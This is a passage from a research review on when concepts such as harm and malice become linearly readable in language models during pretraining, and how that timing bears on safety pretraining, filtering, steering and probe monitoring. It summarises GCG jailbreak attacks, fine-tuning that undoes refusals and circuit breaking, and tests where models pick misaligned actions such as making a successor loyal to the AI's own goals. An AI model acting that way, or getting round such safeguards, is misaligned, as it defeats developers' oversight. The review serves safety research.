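The rest of the argument concerns texts that do settle the concept. After such a text, a word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero, which would require an infinitely large difference in scores. Let v be the difference between the output vectors of a male word and its female counterpart, h₁ an activation from a text that calls for a male word, and h₀ one that calls for a female word. A simplified loss is

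exp(−v · h₁) + exp(v · h₀)

Each step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights to lower the loss, adds some of h₁ to v and subtracts some of h₀. Since the loss never reaches zero, v keeps growing. The updates to "king" minus "queen" and to "man" minus "woman" use the same activations, so their random starting values matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the activations held fixed, the cosine similarity between such differences approaches 1.

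They also trained simple models on artificial data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 and rose rapidly as the loss fell. In Llama 2, differences for the same concept aligned much less closely, but still more closely than those for different concepts.

The theory explains why concepts become linear but not when. It also applies most directly to concepts that determine the next word, such as gender. Whether a passage is harmful may slightly change the probabilities of many later words without determining any one of them. The idea that more useful concepts become linear sooner therefore goes beyond what the theory shows.

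The two findings on grammar fit that extension. Whether the subject is singular or plural determines the choice between "is" and "are", so it often helps prediction, and it was readable in Pythia after 1.1 billion tokens. Whether a whole sentence is well formed rarely helps, because nearly all sentences are, and it became readable in OLMo 2 only after about 12 billion tokens. Both properties depend on several words, so complexity alone doesn't easily explain the gap. But the models and probes also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

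Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on truth comes closer to a controlled test. Raising the share of correct texts from 99% to 99.9% reduced the benefit of checking for falsehoods and made the truth direction appear later. But it also made incorrect texts ten times rarer, so frequency could explain the delay equally well. Refusal is ambiguous in the same way, because training on example conversations both exposes a model to more refusals and increases the benefit of predicting them.

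No published study appears to have measured how much recognising malice, harm or deception would lower the pretraining loss. Researchers could measure this by training two small models on the same text, adding a label for the concept to every passage in one model's copy. The difference in their loss on the original text would show how much the label helps.

### Reorganisations of the whole network

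Changes across the whole network might also determine when concepts emerge. In that case, the representations of very different concepts should change at the same checkpoints, whatever their frequency or complexity.

The strongest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who used crosscoders and found that most new features in Pythia began to form around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Before then, the models mainly learned how often each token appears and which tokens tend to follow which. Their training loss came close to the lowest value possible from those statistics alone, so improving further required learning something else. A separate check with linear probes supports the crosscoder's dates, since the longer a feature's direction was at a checkpoint, the lower the probe's error for that feature tended to be (average correlation −0.87).

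New features also had to fit into the available space. Ge and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here w_i is the feature's direction, ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features, including i. D is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, and ½ for each of two identical features. The total D over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues infer that features from the random weights became compressed to make room for new ones.

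Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, describe a longer sequence in OLMo 2 and Pythia. They measured how many directions the last layer's activations effectively use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the activations' total variance along the i-th principal direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

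The effective rank fell during learning-rate warmup, when the models wrote repetitive text. It then grew two- or threefold, and later shrank as variance concentrated in the dominant directions. In Pythia, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data during the expansion. Accuracy on factual questions improved mostly during the contraction.

These phases are a poor guide to when individual concepts become linearly represented. Li, Agrawal and colleagues didn't track any concept's direction, and OLMo 2 7B went through further expansion and contraction later in training. The dominant directions also carry little of the information that some tasks need. Removing the top ten from Pythia-1B barely changed its accuracy on a science exam, from 84% to 85%, while keeping only those ten cut it to 23%. A concept could therefore become readable along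 a minor direction with little effect on the overall shape of the representations.

The phases may themselves result from word frequency. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced all three in a simple linear model with a softmax output, but only when some classes were more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The common classes separated first. Once the model predicted them with high probability, the rare classes separated along the same dominant directions. When all classes were equally common, the contraction disappeared.

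Some results on recognisable concepts also suggest that many concepts change together. In OLMo 3, probes for seven categories of harm followed almost identical curves. In Pythia-12B, Sawmya and colleagues found that the share of active concept features jumped by 56 percentage points between steps 30,000 and 40,000 (63 to 84 billion tokens), with steep rises in many subjects. But the share had fallen by 32 points over the previous 10,000 steps, which is hard to explain if knowledge grows steadily. Their autoencoder was trained on the final checkpoint, so the jump may reflect the activations rotating into their final arrangement rather than the subjects becoming readable.

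A collective change can't account for the whole order. Loaded words and grammar became readable about 10 billion tokens apart in the same model, and some factual relations became linear while others never did. Ge and colleagues also found that some features form abruptly and others gradually, and that some appear only late in training. In Pythia, the reorganisation around step 1,000 probably sets the earliest point at which most lasting directions can form, but something else must determine the order in which they form after that.

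### When concepts can affect the output

A concept can be readable before the model can express it. The output vectors u, which turn the last activation h into a score for each token, start out random and have to be learned too. Between two checkpoints, a token's score changes by

Δ(h · u) = Δh · u + h · Δu + Δh · Δu

The first term comes from changes in the activation, the second from changes in the output vector, and the third from both together. Researchers can't separate these terms by looking only at a model's answers.

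He and colleagues tracked the output vectors themselves by fitting a crosscoder to them instead of to activations. In three sizes of Pythia, the vectors changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens), which overlaps with the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, also became readable from the output vectors around this time. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories tested were readable by step 1,000. OLMo 2 7B showed a similar early peak of change, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

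At step 512, when the probe could already distinguish singular from plural subjects in Pythia-6.9B, the model chose the correct verb only about half the time. Replacing its output vectors with those from any other intermediate checkpoint didn't improve its accuracy. The model represented the subject's number, but not yet along the direction that separates "is" from "are".

He and colleagues then tested whether the learning rate of the output vectors affects this delay. They trained models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and multiplied that learning rate by 0.25, 1 or 4. For predicting how common the next token would be, the gap between a probe and the model's own output closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once, and output vectors make up 42% of the parameters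 in these small models, against about 10% in Pythia-1B. Still, the result shows that a training setting can change when information reaches the output, even with identical data.

If OLMo 3 has a similar delay, it could have postponed the first successful steering by a few billion tokens. The delay can't explain why steering towards anger failed in Crystal until almost a trillion tokens, because in Pythia the gap had mostly closed soon after the output vectors reorganised.

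### Why frequency and complexity are hard to separate

A combination of words can't be more common than the words in it:

count(A with B) ≤ the smaller of count(A) and count(B)

If "lied" appears 100,000 times in the training data and "protect" appears 200,000 times, they can appear together at most 100,000 times, and probably far fewer. Concepts that depend on combinations therefore tend to have fewer examples. Counting with word lists makes the problem worse, because the lists find blunt expressions of a concept more easily than indirect ones. Usefulness overlaps with both explanations, since a common concept has more chances to improve predictions.

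Measuring how common the character traits are in OLMo 3's training data wouldn't settle which explanation is right. There are only four traits, and three of them have the same onset, so the data are too limited to separate two causes that usually occur together.

The best evidence that frequency affects the order comes from factual relations, partly because they are similar in complexity, each linking a subject to an object, but vary enormously in how often they appear in the training data. No study appears to have held frequency constant and varied complexity for safety-relevant concepts.

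### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could insert invented concepts into ordinary training text and independently control their frequency, complexity and usefulness. Each inserted passage would contain two made-up words and end in one of two made-up outcomes, "zop" or "mib". The first word would come from group A or B and the second from group C or D. Each group would contain 40 words, and all groups would be equally common.

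| First word | Second word | Outcome, simple rule | Outcome, combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | zop | zop |
| A | D | zop | mib |
| B | C | mib | mib |
| B | D | mib | zop |

The outcome depends only on the first word under the simple rule. The combined rule uses both words, and neither predicts the outcome without the other, so the lexical floor is 0.5. The two kinds of passage would otherwise have the same structure and word frequencies. One model could learn several such concepts at once, each with its own vocabulary, and the researchers could swap the vocabularies between training runs.

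They would insert 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 passages per billion tokens for each rule and save checkpoints often. At each checkpoint, a linear probe would predict the outcome from the activation just before it. They would also leave some word pairs out of pretraining and test the probe on those, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising pairs.

To vary usefulness separately, the outcome could follow the rule every time for some concepts and only 90% of the time for others. Knowing a perfectly reliable rule lowers the loss on the outcome word by ln 2, or 0.69. With 90% reliability the saving is

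ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.37

The words would be just as frequent, but knowing the rule would be worth about half as much.

| If this factor decides the order | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Frequency | With ten times as many passages, a concept emerges after about a tenth as much text. The two rules emerge together when their counts match |
| Complexity | The simple rule emerges first at every frequency |
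| Usefulness | At the same frequency and complexity, the reliable rule emerges before the 90% rule |
| Reorganisation | Concepts emerge at the same checkpoints despite different frequencies and rules |

Several factors could affect the order at once. For facts, the predicted onset was T = N / r, where r is how often the examples appear and N is how many the model needs. Complexity might raise N. If so, both rules would emerge sooner if their passages appeared more often, but the combined rule would always need more passages than the other. Adding some concepts only after the first few billion tokens would show whether N changes once the early reorganisation is over.

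A second experiment could test a real concept by repeating the work on toxic text and saving checkpoints. Each original training run took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so this should be affordable for many laboratories. One set of models would train on posts with open insults, another on the same number of posts that express contempt without insulting words, and a third on harmless posts about the same groups of people. Probing every checkpoint for both kinds of toxicity would show whether the indirect kind still emerges later when it is just as common.

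## What does the order imply for safety work during pretraining?

Some safety measures, such as monitoring a model for drift towards malice or steering against it, can't start until the model has a usable direction for malice. Measures that change the training text, such as removing or rewriting harmful passages, don't need a direction and can start with the first batch. When the concept forms would matter for these measures only if the same text affected the model differently before that point than after it.

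### Four start times for the same safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing most directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. The models began with only safe text, and safety data entered the mix at the start, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion), after 60% (360 billion), or never.

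The safety data came from an earlier project. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and used language models to transform the harmful ones:

- Pages with scores of 1 to 3 became texts that explain the context and the risks. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation about racism between a parent and a child.
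- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
- Those dialogues also became educational articles about the moral questions involved.

Some runs also kept harmful text in the data, with a special tag at about 5% of token positions. The tag allows a generation method called SafeBeam, which extends several candidate continuations at once. After each token, SafeBeam computes the probability that the tag would come next in each candidate, discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

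Sam and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model goes along with, in base models, in the same models after instruction tuning that included refusals, and again after further training on school mathematics problems. The problems contain nothing harmful, but such training often weakens refusals. In a separate test, they used GCG, an algorithm that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply.

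| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attacks | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best time to start using safety data depends on how the model generates text and on the kind of attack. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained without safety data was the least safe.

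Starting early didn't make the models less useful. Under ordinary sampling, models with an early start refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but more of their remaining answers were helpful. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. Much of the difference comes from one trivia test, where accuracy was 12.7% with the earliest start and about 6% with the latest start or safe text only. The rewritten pages may have supplied facts that the safe text lacked.

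### Separability and safer behaviour

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the finished models to tell safe web text from unsafe text. The probes did this better in models with an earlier start. The advantage was slight without tags and larger with them, and it appeared in the first, middle and last layers.

The tags give an obvious reason for this. The model scores the tag, like any other token, with a dot product, so learning to predict it pushes the last layer to separate harmful from harmless text along one direction, which amounts to a linear probe inside the model. An earlier start gives that direction more training. (The incentive to recognise harm from the content is strongest before the first tag, which comes after about 20 tokens on average. From then on, the model can predict more tags simply because it has seen one.)

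This also explains why SafeBeam, which relies on the tag's probability, worked best with the earliest start in most tests. But better separation didn't make ordinary sampling safer. The models with a start at 0% had the most separable activations, yet they were the safest only when a program used the separation to choose the output. A monitor or filter can use a readable harm direction, but the model doesn't necessarily act on it.

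### Timing or quantity

An earlier start also means more safety data. The training mix included safety data for all 600 billion tokens in one condition, 480 billion in the next and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of safety data.

That argument isn't conclusive, because a moderate amount of safety data could work better than a large amount whenever it arrives. In the experiment with 4chan posts, toxicity after steering was lowest with a moderate share of toxic text and rose again with more. The study also seems to have pretrained each configuration only once, with error ranges that cover repeated sampling from the same model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens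 and vary only when they appear in training.

### Start times and measured onsets

The best start times don't match the point at which any concept is known to become linearly represented. In the OLMo models, loaded words, sentiment and malice all had usable directions by 12.6 billion tokens, and some information about truth was readable by 42 billion. If the 1.7B models were similar, all these onsets would fall between the first two start times, 0 and 120 billion tokens. Testing whether onset matters would require start times of perhaps 5, 15 and 50 billion tokens.

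In OLMo 3 7B, a harm direction that still worked after post-training appeared at about 336 billion tokens. That is close to 360 billion, where one set of interventions on the 1.7B models started, but probably by coincidence. OLMo 3 7B has four times as many parameters as those models and different training data, and starting the interventions at 120 billion tokens worked about as well or better. The 1.7B models had also trained only on safe text until their interventions began, which could have delayed their harm directions. The probes covered only finished models, so nobody knows when harm became readable in any of the 1.7B models.

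Sam and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that a model should first learn general language and knowledge, because early safety data might teach it shallow rules instead of robust ones. This would favour introducing safety data later, but the argument concerns the whole network's development rather than when the model begins to represent harm.

### The contribution of each kind of rewriting

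Maini and colleagues trained same-sized models, adding one more intervention with each model. Each intervention was in place from the start of training. They measured the rates below after instruction tuning and mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
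| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| Complete system, including tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Before the mathematics training, the instruction-tuned models all looked similarly safe, so the changes to pretraining mainly affected how well safe behaviour survived later training. But the table can't be used to rank the three kinds of text, because each was tested only on top of the previous ones and also increased the amount of data.

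A comparison in the same paper supports safety pretraining as a package more than it supports early tags in particular. The attack success rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in instruction tuning. But the 8% matches the result for the complete system, and the other model had standard pretraining, so the second model seems to have lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education as well as early tags.

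### Removing harmful text while keeping the concept of harm

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe, raising the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues explain that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. Similarly, in the 4chan experiment, training on a moderate amount of toxic text made it easier to steer the model away from toxicity.

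Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological weapons. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, sent those documents to a small classifier and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

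The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. When the questions listed no answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards from post-training within several hundred.

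Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards they compared, acts directly on representations. It fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to what they were before, which is meant to scramble any linear representation of the content. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the models trained on filtered data the knowledge they lacked.

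Filtering has a different weakness, which is that the filtered models could use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a passage with the answer.

The two sets of results are compatible if knowledge and behaviour depend on data differently. Answering a question about a virus takes precise facts that only a small share of documents contain, whereas writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request takes no such facts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in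 model size, filter and test.

Safe-only models may be able to represent harm well enough but fail because they lack examples of what to do about it. Without tags, an early start made harmful text only slightly more separable, yet it changed behaviour noticeably. Refusal dialogues and moral education supply such examples, which fits their large effect. Probing the safe-only and unfiltered models for harm in the same way at many checkpoints would help to decide whether the safe-only model lacks the representation or the examples.

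A filter that lets through a few dozen statements of a dangerous fact may fail, even if the fact never becomes linearly represented. In the earlier results on frequency, OLMo 7B learned most stars' constellations from an average of only about 21 co-occurrences each. Filtering individual tokens is a newer option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports Rathi and Radford's finding that it removed an unwanted ability with less damage to useful ones than filtering whole documents did, and that it worked better in larger models.

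### Text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add text that depicts the behaviour they want. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with stories, articles and research papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and chooses the safe option. The documents made up about 1% of the training tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each test question offered a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

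| Base model | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on topics the documents hadn't covered. Some of the effect survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

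Tice and colleagues also varied the timing, adding the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, only during midtraining (the last 9% of the run), or only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of which were these documents. In the base models, later insertion had a larger effect. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2% when the documents were added throughout and 15.2% when they were added only in the final stage. The final stage used 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion when they were added throughout.

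This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a developer has to intervene when a trait first forms. A character's malice had a usable direction in OLMo 3 after 0.2% of pretraining, yet here adding text only in the last 1% of the run achieved nearly as much as adding it throughout. The comparison is imperfect because the final stage added training that the other models didn't receive, and each version was trained only once. But the late version had far less added text, which makes its result more impressive.

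Choosing between two described actions is a weak test of how an AI system would act. The researchers also didn't measure any direction in the activations, so the results don't show whether the documents changed how the model represents malice or only which character it expects an AI assistant to be. All versions with the added text lost an average of 2 to 4 percentage points on general benchmarks, and the text didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more broadly.

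Data seen late in pretraining can also do damage. Text about misaligned AI had no lasting harmful effect when it was spread over the whole run, and after post-training the model trained this way made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. When such text came late, the increase in misaligned choices persisted. At least for this kind of text, checking the data carefully matters more towards the end of pretraining than at the start.

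### Steering against a trait during training

Preventative steering requires a direction for the unwanted trait, so it can't start until the model represents that trait linearly. Chen and colleagues, who developed persona vectors, tested it during fine-tuning in 2025. Surprisingly, it uses ordinary steering to push the model *towards* the trait, adding the trait's vector to the activations at each training step.

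*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that if a developer adds a vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction itself to fit the data. Suppose a model's activations have an average position of 2 along the direction for malice, and the model would fit the fine-tuning data best at 5. Ordinary training would change the weights until the position reached 5. If the developer adds 3 along that direction during training, the model already fits the data, so training should change the weights very little. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the position returns to 2.

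Barez and colleagues report that the method limits how much of a trait the model acquires. They also found that movement along a trait's vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the change in the model's personality. Comparing training examples with the vector in advance could also identify those likely to cause the trait.

No published study appears to have used preventative steering during pretraining. In OLMo 3, it could begin at about 13 billion tokens, with more than 99% of the run remaining. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so steering along an early vector would move activations mostly at right angles to the final one. The developer would have to extract new vectors as training continued.

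Pretraining also differs from fine-tuning in its aim. Fine-tuning data may contain a trait that the developer doesn't want at all, but in pretraining the model has to represent malice to predict what a villain will say. If a constant push were applied over trillions of tokens, the later layers might learn to compensate for it, and removing it at the end could disrupt the model. Applying the push only in midtraining would be a more modest first experiment, because the directions change less by then and the stage is short.

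Cloud and colleagues describe another approach, gradient routing, which can start before the model represents a concept linearly. The developer labels training text by concept and lets text about a given concept update only chosen parts of the network. This concentrates what the model learns about the concept in those parts, which the developer can later disable. The method requires labels from the beginning of training, and it doesn't make the model safer until those parts are disabled.

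### Monitoring with an old probe

The simplest way to monitor pretraining would be to fit a probe once and apply it to every later checkpoint. Whether this works depends on how much the concept's direction moves. A probe fitted before Pythia's reorganisation at around 2 billion tokens would probably fail afterwards. In OLMo 3, the early directions for moral content moved much less than the early trait vectors.

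Maruyama and Pace came closest to testing reuse directly, by transferring harm directions between checkpoints of OLMo 3. Even very early directions worked throughout pretraining, but vocabulary could explain much of that. An old probe that detects words such as "bomb" would keep working even if the representation of harm changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested reuse for steering, which depends on the model responding to a vector rather than on a probe classifying its activations.

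The threshold may need to change even if the direction stays the same. In the earlier example with four reviews, the threshold was 8 and the dull film's review scored 7. If every activation doubled in length, that review would score 14 and count as positive. The ranking would not change, so AUROC would still be perfect while the monitor raised false alarms. A test of reuse should therefore report errors at a fixed threshold as well as AUROC.

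### The cost of refitting

Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint avoids most of these problems. No published study appears to have measured the cost, but a rough estimate is easy. Suppose the researcher uses 2,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens. Running a model on text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the cost equals that of training on about 67,000 tokens. One step of OLMo 3 7B covers 4.2 million, so

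cost of one refit ≈ 67,000 / 4,200,000 ≈ 1.6% of a training step

Refitting the probe every 1,000 training steps would add less than 0.002% to the compute used for pretraining. Even running the model on a million labelled texts of 50 tokens each would take only about as much compute as four training steps. Fitting the probe itself takes negligible compute by comparison, and the researcher can reuse the same labels every time.

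Checking the probes takes more effort, because a new probe may rely on a different cue from the old one with no loss of accuracy. The researcher would therefore need to repeat the tests on unseen kinds of text and the word-count baselines. Keeping the old probe for comparison would help. If the old probe fails while the new one succeeds, the representation has probably moved. If both fail, the concept has become harder to detect with a probe.

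The tags from *Safety Pretraining* could be another way to avoid refitting a probe. The model keeps learning to predict the tag as its weights change, so the tag's probability works like a probe that is updated throughout training. Maini and colleagues included tagged examples in instruction tuning to preserve the link between the tag and harmful content. They used the tag to choose safer output, but it could also flag harmful content at each checkpoint. However, it would reproduce any mistakes in the original labels, and developers can tag only the concepts they thought of before training.

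A monitor would be more useful if it raised an alarm when activations on neutral prompts about an AI assistant moved towards malice, rather than when a malice direction first appeared. Any competent model of human text has to represent malice, so the appearance of that direction is no reason for alarm. Chen and colleagues tracked this kind of movement during fine-tuning, but early pretraining checkpoints may have no stable assistant character to measure.

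Barez and colleagues write that a complete system would monitor a quantity at checkpoints, define its acceptable range in advance, intervene when it leaves that range, and check that the intervention worked. They found no published system that does all of this at scale. Nearly all evidence for internal early warnings comes from researchers who examined saved checkpoints already knowing what the model went on to do. A developer could use onsets from one run to predict those of the next, since abilities generally emerge at similar stages in repeated runs, although some runs differ substantially.

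### Early formation as a reason to intervene early

An early onset would justify early intervention if a concept's early form constrained its later development, making later intervention less effective. The best evidence for such constraints comes from very small models. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck et al., 2026) trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Examples in the prompt showed which task applied. One group of models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. The other started with 90% of its examples from one task and moved gradually to an even mix.

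All 100 models with the uneven start learned to do both tasks on new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 with the even mix. When the successful models were then trained to refuse one task, those with the uneven start kept performing the other, while those with the even mix began to refuse it too.

The difference came from how the tasks were arranged in the network. When the researchers disabled second-layer attention in the models that started mostly with last-symbol copying, accuracy fell to 2% on first-symbol copying but stayed at 99% on last-symbol copying. In the models with the even mix, both fell to roughly half. The order of the training data therefore determined whether later training could change one behaviour without affecting the other. Starting mostly with first-symbol copying worked too, so which task came first mattered less than learning them one after the other.

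The result suggests that a model might more easily treat harmless and harmful requests differently if it learned about them at different times. It doesn't show that safety data should come first, and copying symbols is a very different task from recognising harm. In the 1.7B models, delayed starts separated the two kinds of request in time, and the models did well under ordinary sampling. But their probes separated safe from harmful text less well, so the mechanism may not be the same.

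Evidence from larger models casts doubt on whether an early direction determines what comes later. In OLMo 3, trait vectors kept changing direction during pretraining, and post-training then rotated the moral directions and made steering towards evil less effective. Adding a billion tokens of text about aligned AI at the end of training also worked nearly as well as adding such text throughout.

Further training can weaken safeguards added in post-training, as when mathematics training erodes refusals or Wikipedia text undoes circuit breaking. That is a good reason to act during pretraining, but pretraining continues for trillions of tokens after most measured onsets, which leaves time to act after a concept becomes linearly represented. The case for acting from the start is clearest for dangerous knowledge, because a filter can't remove what a model has already learned. This holds regardless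 of when a direction forms, and the filter has to stay in place until pretraining ends.

A developer who wants to shape a model's behaviour would learn more from changing a small model's training data at several different points in pretraining than from knowing when each concept becomes linearly represented. A probe or steering vector becomes available when the concept is linearly represented, but nobody has yet shown that this is also the best time to change the training data.
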